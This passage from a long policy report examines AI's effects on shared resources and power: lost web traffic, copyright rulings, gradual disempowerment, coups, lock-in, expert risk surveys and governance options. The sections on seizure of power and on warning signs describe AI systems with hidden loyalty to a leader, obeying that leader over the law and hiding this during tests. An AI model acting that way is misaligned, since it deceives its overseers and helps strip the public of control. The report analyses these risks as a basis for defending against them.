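A chatbot can also answer a question without sending the reader to the source. Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8 per cent in 2025 compared with the same months in 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for video. The Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without one. The two sets of searches may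 have differed in other ways, because Google is more likely to summarise answers to simple questions.

Fewer visits could eventually mean fewer contributors, since most Wikipedia editors start as readers. So far there is little clear evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia. The evidence is much stronger for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people could use it. Monthly questions peaked at more than 200,000 in 2014 and fell below 4,000 in December 2025. The decline began long before ChatGPT, so AI is only part of the cause.

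An answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later has the same problem, whereas an answer from a chatbot usually helps one person. If programmers stop publishing answers, future models will also have less to learn from. AI developers can partly replace those answers with documentation, private conversations and tests that check whether code works.

### Blocking, licensing and the courts

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. A study of widely used training data found that between 2023 and 2024, the most important sites restricted more than a quarter of the text that came from them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and to test a system for charging crawlers. It reported that Anthropic's crawlers fetched about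 38,000 pages for each visitor Anthropic sent back to a site, OpenAI's about 1,100 and Google's about 5. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, and its ratios are probably too high because its method misses some visits from apps.

Blocking can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Some news publishers have restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, because they fear that AI developers will copy their articles from it. Researchers and readers then lose part of the public record.

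Publishers can also sell access. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Such deals favour large publishers, which can spread legal costs over far more articles than a blogger can. They also favour large developers, because a start-up may not be able to afford the same material. Wikimedia charges heavy commercial users for a fast, reliable feed, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. The money helps pay for the servers, but the volunteers who wrote the articles are not paid.

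Courts have not settled whether developers need permission. In the United States the main question is whether training is "fair use", an exception to copyright. The main rulings of 2025 point in different directions:

| Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US district court, February | Copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use. An appeals court heard the case in December. |
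| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, June | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. |
| Kadrey v. Meta | US district court, June | Meta won, but the judge said that authors with better evidence of lost sales might win. |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | English High Court, November | The trained model was not itself an illegal copy. Getty received permission to appeal. |
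| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich regional court, November | A model that had memorised song lyrics infringed copyright. OpenAI could appeal. |

Authors have more recourse than most satellite operators or electricity customers because they can sue, but only if they can afford a lawsuit or join a group claim. The Anthropic settlement was compensation for piracy rather than for training itself, which the judge had ruled lawful. A developer that buys and scans books may therefore owe their authors nothing more.

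Many contributors do benefit from AI's use of their work. A chatbot can explain a Wikipedia article in simpler words or translate it, often for free, and Wikipedia's editors can use it as easily as anyone else. But this wider access does not fund new articles, and a local newspaper still needs money to pay its reporters.

### Where concentration itself causes the trouble

The table compares the three cases.

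| | Electricity and water | Orbit and spectrum | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Companies and public bodies own grids; water rights vary | Nobody owns orbits; states license frequencies | Authors usually own copyright; site owners control servers |
| Who sets the rules? | Regulators, grid operators and city councils | National regulators and the International Telecommunication Union | Legislatures, courts, site owners and search engines |
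| Who gains most? | AI companies and owners of existing power plants | Large operators and their customers | AI developers, their users and large publishers |
| Who bears the cost? | Other customers, sometimes in other states | Other operators and astronomers | Small publishers and volunteer sites |
| What can outsiders do? | Join rate cases or complain to FERC | Object to a regulator, often a foreign one | Block crawlers or sue |

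Much of the trouble with electricity comes from demand growing faster than supply, which many small users could also cause. If millions of households bought electric cars and charged them at peak times, PJM would need the same extra capacity, and prices would rise just as much. A customer's size matters more for local wires and water, because a single data centre can need a new power line that becomes useless if the company cancels. Large customers can also negotiate privately, and the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) complains that their agreements with utilities are often confidential and do not protect other customers. But a regulator can require a few dozen companies to sign 14-year contracts, which it could hardly require of millions of car owners.

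Crowding in orbit does not depend on how concentrated ownership is either. A hundred operators with 100 satellites each would create about as many possible collisions as one operator with 10,000, and would find it harder to coordinate. SpaceX's dominance causes different problems. The company has priority in many frequencies, it launches satellites for some of its competitors, and a country that relies on Starlink has few alternatives if SpaceX withdraws the service.

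For public knowledge, concentration matters much more to websites' loss of visitors than to the load on their servers. A thousand small developers could overload a site's servers as badly as a few large ones, and probably worse if each copied the whole site separately. Google uses the same crawler for its search results and for the AI summaries that appear above them. In 2025 a site could keep its text out of the summaries only by giving up ordinary previews in search or leaving Google's results altogether. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content that December. A newspaper that refuses Google loses nearly all its search visitors. If ten search engines had equal shares of the market, it could refuse one that summarised its articles without payment and lose only about a tenth of them.

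## Could this concentration become catastrophic?

Concentration becomes catastrophic if most people lose their say over the future and have no realistic way to get it back. A cartel that overcharges for ten years does harm, but a court can still break it up. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, therefore count a case as extreme only if AI helps a few people gain power, they use it to disempower a majority, and nobody can contest or reverse the result. This could happen if people slowly lose bargaining power, if someone deliberately seizes power, or if whoever is in charge when AI becomes decisive makes the rules permanent.

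### Gradual disempowerment

States and companies treat people well partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff and customers. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need may protect people even more than voting does, and that AI could remove the need without anyone intending it.

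In this account, firms that replace staff with AI undercut firms that do not, and governments automate for fear of falling behind other states. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and so does the source of tax revenue. Companies use some of their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. People also lose the means to resist. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and 20 per cent from AI companies, a strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 40 per cent of its revenue. If the proportions are reversed, the same strike costs it 10 per cent.

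In the milder outcome, people stay well off but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. A basic income would help people financially, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The argument assumes that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. Pensioners don't fit this assumption well. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, at least partly because they vote. But pensioners also have allies in their working children and in younger voters, who expect to grow old themselves. People whose work AI had replaced might have fewer allies, though they would have far more votes if they were most of the population.

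### Oil states as a test

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments need less from their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use by the token, makes the same comparison but wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have used oil money to give citizens free schooling, health care and many public jobs. But citizens have little say over who governs them. If the comparison holds, AI wealth may threaten people's political power more than their living standards.

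The evidence on whether oil causes authoritarian rule is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data from 1971 to 1997 on 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that many of these countries might have been autocracies even without oil. They followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil money until governments took control of it in the 1970s. They found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after that. Together, the studies suggest that oil does more to help existing autocracies survive than to destroy democracies.

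Local studies test the tax mechanism more directly. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in 2013 that Brazilian towns with oil revenue reported much higher spending, but their public services and household incomes barely improved. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that extra money from local taxes improved schools, health care and water supply more than the same amount from oil royalties. Governments seem to spend more carefully when the money comes from their own residents.

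Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when it began producing oil in 1971. It saves its oil revenue in a fund now worth about $2 trillion and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Norway is good evidence that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong when the money arrives. But its government still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so it has never been in the position that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

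The Gulf states complicate the theory in another way. Foreigners make up roughly 95 per cent of Qatar's workforce but have few political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits even though the economy depends much less on their labour. People's power therefore depends not only on whether they are needed, but also on whether they can organise and whether the state counts them as members.

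Oil states also need people to enforce their rule. Oil money did not save Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011, when many of his soldiers and officials changed sides and NATO bombed his forces. If AI could replace soldiers and police as well as taxpayers, it would remove a check that even the richest oil states have faced, so we cannot use the evidence from oil states to predict what would happen.

### Seizure of power by a small group

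A leader might also take power on purpose, for familiar reasons. A president may fear prosecution after leaving office, a general may believe that only emergency powers can defeat a rival country, and an executive may trust his own judgement more than the voters'. Leaders who try this usually fail in established democracies because they need help from many people, who can refuse.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. It said the vote succeeded partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

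Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let people seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law, systems with a hidden loyalty to someone, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable models. The danger grows as AI takes over military and government work, a few people gain the power to command it, and nobody outside that group can see or veto their orders.

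The catastrophic scenario depends on institutions handing over this work before they have built checks on who commands the AI. They have good reasons not to. For example, a general who accepts a system that answers only to the president gives up his own power to refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says militaries will hopefully be cautious, but warns that competition between great powers could rush them. It also notes that taking over one government, even the most powerful, would fall well short of controlling the world.

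Some checks are already missing. At the White House in September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commitment gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Laws in California, New York and Illinois partly fill this gap for developers, but a state legislature cannot decide whom the federal armed forces' AI should obey.

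*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that better surveillance might expose a group plotting a coup, but could also help a government find and silence dissenters. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who is allowed to see the data.

### Lock-in

Most regimes have eventually loosened because rulers died, supporters changed their minds or rivals overtook them. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose his successor and believed he had secured his regime's future. He died in 1975, and about three years later Spain had a democratic constitution, which his successor had helped bring about.

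Advanced AI could weaken all of these forces for change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that stores a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Unlike Franco's successor, the copies would stay loyal. Lock-in could even happen by consent. Two countries might let AI enforce a treaty between them, then be unable to leave it even if both came to regret it.

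Rivals would also matter less if a small lead kept growing. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but the leader is one period ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where output at time t is e^t, the leader always stays e, or about 2.7, times larger. Suppose instead that growth itself speeds up, so that output is e^(t²). The ratio between the two is then

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

It starts at 2.7 and reaches about 20 after one period and nearly 150 after two. The follower has made no mistakes and is growing faster than ever, but it no longer has much chance of challenging the leader.

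Lock-in requires that the AI's loyalties stay fixed and that no serious rival remains. A regime can keep its old model for as long as it likes only if it has no rivals. Otherwise it has to keep replacing old models with better ones, and each replacement might change the AI's loyalties. The growth example also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader, but leads in AI have so far usually lasted only months. Lock-in therefore looks unlikely unless one country or alliance first pulls far ahead, or the major powers agree to a single set of rules.

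The three dangers could also reinforce one another. 80,000 Hours argues that a group that seized a government could more easily gain wealth and control over information, and that both would in turn make a seizure easier. People who had already lost their economic leverage would find it harder to resist a seizure.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

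| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new measures (95% confidence interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics ("racing") | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

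The 18 per cent figure also covers outcomes less severe than permanent disempowerment. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The definition of power centralisation also included the unfair distribution of benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of inequality.

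The experts may also be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and it places power centralisation close to weapons, which governments already treat as a serious danger.

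### Reasons for doubt

A few organisations can control a great deal without causing a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how AI might lead to disaster and which safeguards would have to fail. They conclude that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why every means of correcting it fails.

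American history supports the view that concentration need not be catastrophic. While the largest corporations increased their share of corporate assets from the 1930s onwards, the country introduced unemployment insurance and, with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, finally secured the vote for most Black citizens in the South. However, those corporations needed millions of workers, so this history does not show what happens when large organisations can do without them.

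Change may also come slowly enough for people to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one group to gain a decisive lead. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that in safety-critical work the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

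Part of their case rests on a growing gap they see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. If that gap persists, a developer is less likely to get far ahead of its rivals by automating its research.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sudden seizure of power or a quick lock-in, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario needs no sudden jump and could unfold over decades. Slow change gives people time to act, but it can also make each step look too small to be worth opposing. Kapoor and colleagues do not think existing institutions will cope unaided, either. They want serious reforms and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

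*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents would operate. To the objection that such companies would gradually disempower people, it replies that people can still elect governments to regulate AI. Voters could, for example, ban AI from critical sectors or let an AI company grow only as it proved trustworthy.

Democracy in rich countries has been very durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If AI makes countries richer, that should help democracy survive. But all of those rich democracies also depended on their citizens' work, so the finding cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers. 80,000 Hours adds that elections every few years may have little influence if AI changes the world much faster than that. Kulveit and colleagues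 warn that elected politicians could also come to rely on AI to draft and explain laws, so that voting would change little besides who is in office.

Property protects people less reliably than votes do, because some people own much more of it than others. Someone with shares in AI companies could do well even if wages collapsed, but the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households. A worker's expectation of a job is not property, and is more like the customary use of the English commons, which villagers often lost without compensation.

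### Few developers or many?

Efforts to spread control of AI could make other disasters more likely. A regulator can inspect three developers more thoroughly than thirty, and a developer with few competitors has less reason to skip safety tests. If each of thirty developers independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent a year. With three developers, it would be about 3 per cent.

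In this example, reducing the number of developers from thirty to three produces nearly all of the gain in safety. Going from three to one adds little and removes the competitors that customers, employees and governments could otherwise turn to. The example also leaves out misuse of power by the developers, which becomes more dangerous as their number falls.

Even a few developers can end up in a race, since two determined rivals are enough. A monopoly can even start one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competition can favour whoever is most willing to take risks, because careful companies and countries fall behind or lower their standards to keep up.

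The Delphi study does not settle the matter, because its confidence intervals for power centralisation and racing overlap almost completely when nobody takes new measures. With practical measures, the estimate for racing falls more than the estimate for power centralisation, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, which may mean the experts consider racing easier to fix. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can hold the people in control to account.

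A society can recover from many accidents and attacks, and learn from them, as long as it keeps the power to change its rules. Permanent disempowerment removes that power, which is a reason to favour some diffusion of AI. This argument is much weaker for technology that could kill a large part of the population, for example by enabling an engineered pandemic. There may be good reason to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few actors even if most AI stays widely available.

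### What would raise or lower concern

Some of the premises are observable, at least in part.

| Danger | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments rely less on taxing workers, and then cut services or restrict voting | Governments with large AI revenues keep fair elections and good services |
| Seizure of power | Armed forces adopt AI that answers to one office, or a developer keeps a far stronger model for a few insiders | Outside auditors can check whom an AI obeys, and tests show that it refuses illegal orders |
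| Lock-in | One country's or developer's lead grows from months to years, or AI enforces agreements that have no end date | Rivals keep catching up, and new governments reverse their predecessors' decisions about AI |

Tax revenue is the easiest of these to track. In OECD countries, personal income tax and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue, while taxes on company profits make up about an eighth. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI. Hidden loyalties in an AI system would be much harder to observe, because whoever put them there would want the system to behave normally during tests.

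## Who could govern shared resources, and what has worked?

Someone has to limit the use of a shared resource or pay for its upkeep, and the people who depend on it need a way to object. Most proposals give decisions about use and upkeep to one of five groups.

| Approach | Who decides? | Who can object? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Regulators and judges | The company, its rivals and its customers | It takes years, or leaves the company's main advantage alone |
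| Public ownership or investment | Governments and public managers | Voters | Governments divert the money or stay dependent on private suppliers |
| Company governance | Boards, founders and trustees | Shareholders and sometimes staff | Insiders change the rules or do not use their powers |
| Agreement between states | Governments | Any government, by staying out | The states that matter most do not join |
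| Government by users | Users or their representatives | Members | Members leave, or let others do the work |

### Competition law

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, whereas competition authorities usually act after they suspect a company of breaking the law. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud gatekeepers on 8 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

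A service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, among other tests. Neither cloud service met these thresholds. Cloud companies sell mostly to other firms, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission applied a broader test. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives reasons including the high cost of switching and the growing importance of AI tools when businesses choose a cloud. Amazon and Microsoft could examine the evidence and reply before the final decision.

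Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), and risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that they must let customers transfer data continuously and switch between the software services on their clouds. But few of the DMA's other duties fit cloud services, and the European Commission is still investigating whether the law suits them. Easier switching would help a hospital that wants to leave Azure only if another cloud company had chips available.

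The EU's Digital Markets Act has had some effect on the services it already covered. More than 40 companies, most of them small, have adopted tools that let users transfer their data, and rival browsers report a surge in use since phones began to offer a choice of browser. These results come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), which assesses a law the Commission itself enforces, after only two years. By then the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, and four were still open.

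American judges have found that Google broke the law, but they have been less willing to order its breakup. In the search case, Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), the court's remedies last six years. During that time, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, and it must share some of its index and click data with qualified competitors. It may still pay to be the default if the contract is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year.

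The judge refused to order the sale of Google's browser, Chrome, through which Americans make 20 per cent of their searches. He said that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", and that Google's lawful conduct, such as making a better search engine, had also helped it keep its monopoly.

The second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. In September 2026 another judge let Google keep both its advertising exchange and the program publishers use to manage their space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that Google must make both work with rivals' products on equal terms for six years, not the 15 the government wanted. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Commission had taken the view that only a sale would fix the same conduct. Vaheesan,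 whose employer supported the government in both cases, argues that the remedies leave Google with the tools it used to break the law.

The government lost its case against Meta outright in November 2025, when a judge ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly and could keep Instagram and WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*). *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the judge as saying that apps kept "surging and receding", which made the market's boundaries hard to fix. The government has asked an appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

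These cases are slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the two sides were still seeking a date for their appeals in late 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and the judges in both Google cases treated possible competition from AI as a reason for caution. A long case can therefore lead to a weaker remedy, because the market changes before the judge chooses one.

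An older case suggests that forced sharing works when rivals can also reach customers. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications. They found no effect within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep rivals away from customers. Google's rivals may have the same problem if they get its data but cannot afford to outbid it for the default position on the iPhone.

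### Public ownership and investment

A government can also own computing power and decide who uses it. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and researchers apply for time on it. Its computing power is about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It gives universities more computing power than they could otherwise afford, but not enough to train a leading model.

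The EU has a much larger plan for up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres, costing about €30 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and its member states hope to provide over €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July 2026. Even the full €30 billion would be less than a tenth of what five American technology companies invested in 2025.

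Private investors would supply two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories and would want customers who can pay, which may leave less room for universities and charities. Stan also notes that the chips would still be American, so the US government could restrict the supply. Public compute therefore does more to widen access than to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, unless the government also has its own source of chips.

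Citizens can also share in the income from a resource without managing it. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

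Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could set the amount each year. Residents each received $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. They can vote against politicians who cut the dividend, but the state may still cut it if it needs money for schools.

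Norway's fund pays no dividend. The government spends part of the fund through the ordinary budget, so parliament decides who benefits. The fund also owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and votes at annual meetings. But in November 2025, parliament suspended the rules under which the fund sold shares on ethical grounds. The finance minister had warned that these rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest technology companies. A public fund has less reason to discipline companies when it depends on a few of them for its returns.

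A fund based on AI profits would have to be enormous to replace many people's wages. Even paying $1,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund spent 3 per cent of its value each year, as Norway aims to, it would need about $11 trillion, more than five times the size of Norway's fund. Such a fund would give people money, but little say over how AI companies use electricity, orbits or public knowledge.

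### Company governance

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, sets out an unusual division of power. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, so they do not profit when the share price rises. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost every other question.

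The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its strength depends on how hard it is to amend.

This structure gives Anthropic some protection from investors who want it to take more risks for quicker profits. The trust could elect directors who would dismiss a reckless chief executive, for example. But public shareholders have almost no control, and outsiders have none, including households whose electricity bills rise because of Anthropic's data centres and writers whose work Anthropic uses. The arrangement relies on the trustees and founders to take such people's interests into account.

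Formal power over a company can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Anthropic's trustees might meet similar resistance if they tried to slow the company down, because many employees would lose money. Voluntary restraint can also fall short even without a dispute, as it did in SeaBOS, the seafood companies' initiative.

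### Agreement between states

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement about a shared resource. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

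Several conditions made this easier than most environmental problems:

- A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs.
- Companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost.
- The United States expected to gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend on replacing CFCs, even if it acted alone.
- Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.
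- Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped to pay their costs.

Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had started to rise again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

AI meets some of these conditions. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, so governments could monitor the supply. They can also find a large data centre from the heat it gives off. But software is easy to copy and hide, and a government that gives up the most capable AI has no substitute for it. Countries may also see an advantage in continuing to develop AI while others stop, whereas a country that continued to make CFCs would have damaged its own people's health and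 lost trade.

Agreement on AI has not gone far. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

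The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. An agreement can still work when some countries are missing. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had agreed to help pay. The United States and China have less reason to join the Paris Call, which offers them no money and has no trade penalties for staying out.

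### Government by users

Elinor Ostrom's cases suggest that users manage a resource better when they help to make its rules. Governing a large resource takes more than one group of users, though. Polycentric governance divides the work among several authorities, none of which has full control. In Maine's lobster fishery, for example, state law bans catching small lobsters and egg-bearing females. Since 1995, fishers in each zone have also elected councils, which can propose limits on the number of traps. A limit needs the support of two-thirds of those who vote.

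Maine's lobster catch grew several times over between the 1980s and 2016, but warmer water and fewer cod, which eat young lobsters, also helped. The catch has since fallen. The councils can decide how many traps each boat uses, but they have no control over whether the water becomes too warm for lobsters.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI in which some AI systems count as a fourth holder of power beside people, states and businesses, and each of the four checks the others. The paper classes AI systems this way because of what they do, and does not treat them as persons. The proposal is for democracies with market economies and is an untested theory. Under such a system, a company might blame its AI for decisions the company could have prevented, so the law would still have to specify which people are responsible.

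Data trusts apply a similar idea to information. A trustee decides who may use a group's data, and has a legal duty to act in the group's interests. Few large ones exist. In Toronto, the Google affiliate Sidewalk Labs proposed one for data from a new neighbourhood, but critics objected to the company's role in designing it, and the company abandoned the neighbourhood project in 2020. UK Biobank, a charity that works in a similar way, has been more successful. It gives approved researchers access to health data from 500,000 volunteers, who can withdraw but do not vote on who gets access.

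Vincent and colleagues argue that people who produce information should bargain collectively with AI developers. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would form groups, and each group's representatives would negotiate over payment, permitted uses and what developers must report. They argue that regulation alone would be too slow and that AI companies have too much political influence over it. Developers could gain too, because people who share in the benefits have more reason to supply accurate data.

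The hard part is keeping members of the group from selling on their own. Suppose ten archives cover the same subject, and a developer needs only one of them, which is worth $10 million to it. If the archives compete, the price may fall almost to zero. If they bargain together, they might get $8 million, or $800,000 each. But any one archive could offer its collection for $2 million, which would earn it $1.2 million more than its share and save the developer $6 million. The others would then have to undercut it or sell nothing.

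If the developer needs all ten archives, the danger is that each owner will refuse to sell unless it gets a large share. If each demands $2 million, there is no deal. A single negotiator solves this problem more easily, because an archive earns nothing by leaving the group. Collective bargaining is therefore likely to work best for material that a developer cannot replace, such as specialist medical records, and worst for ordinary news and web pages.

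Members also need legal protection, since competitors who agree on a price usually break competition law. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create an exemption (a "safe harbour") for such groups. They also want producers to publish in ways that stop developers from obtaining the material by other means. If a developer can use a pirated copy, or the output of another model trained on the material, it has little reason to pay.

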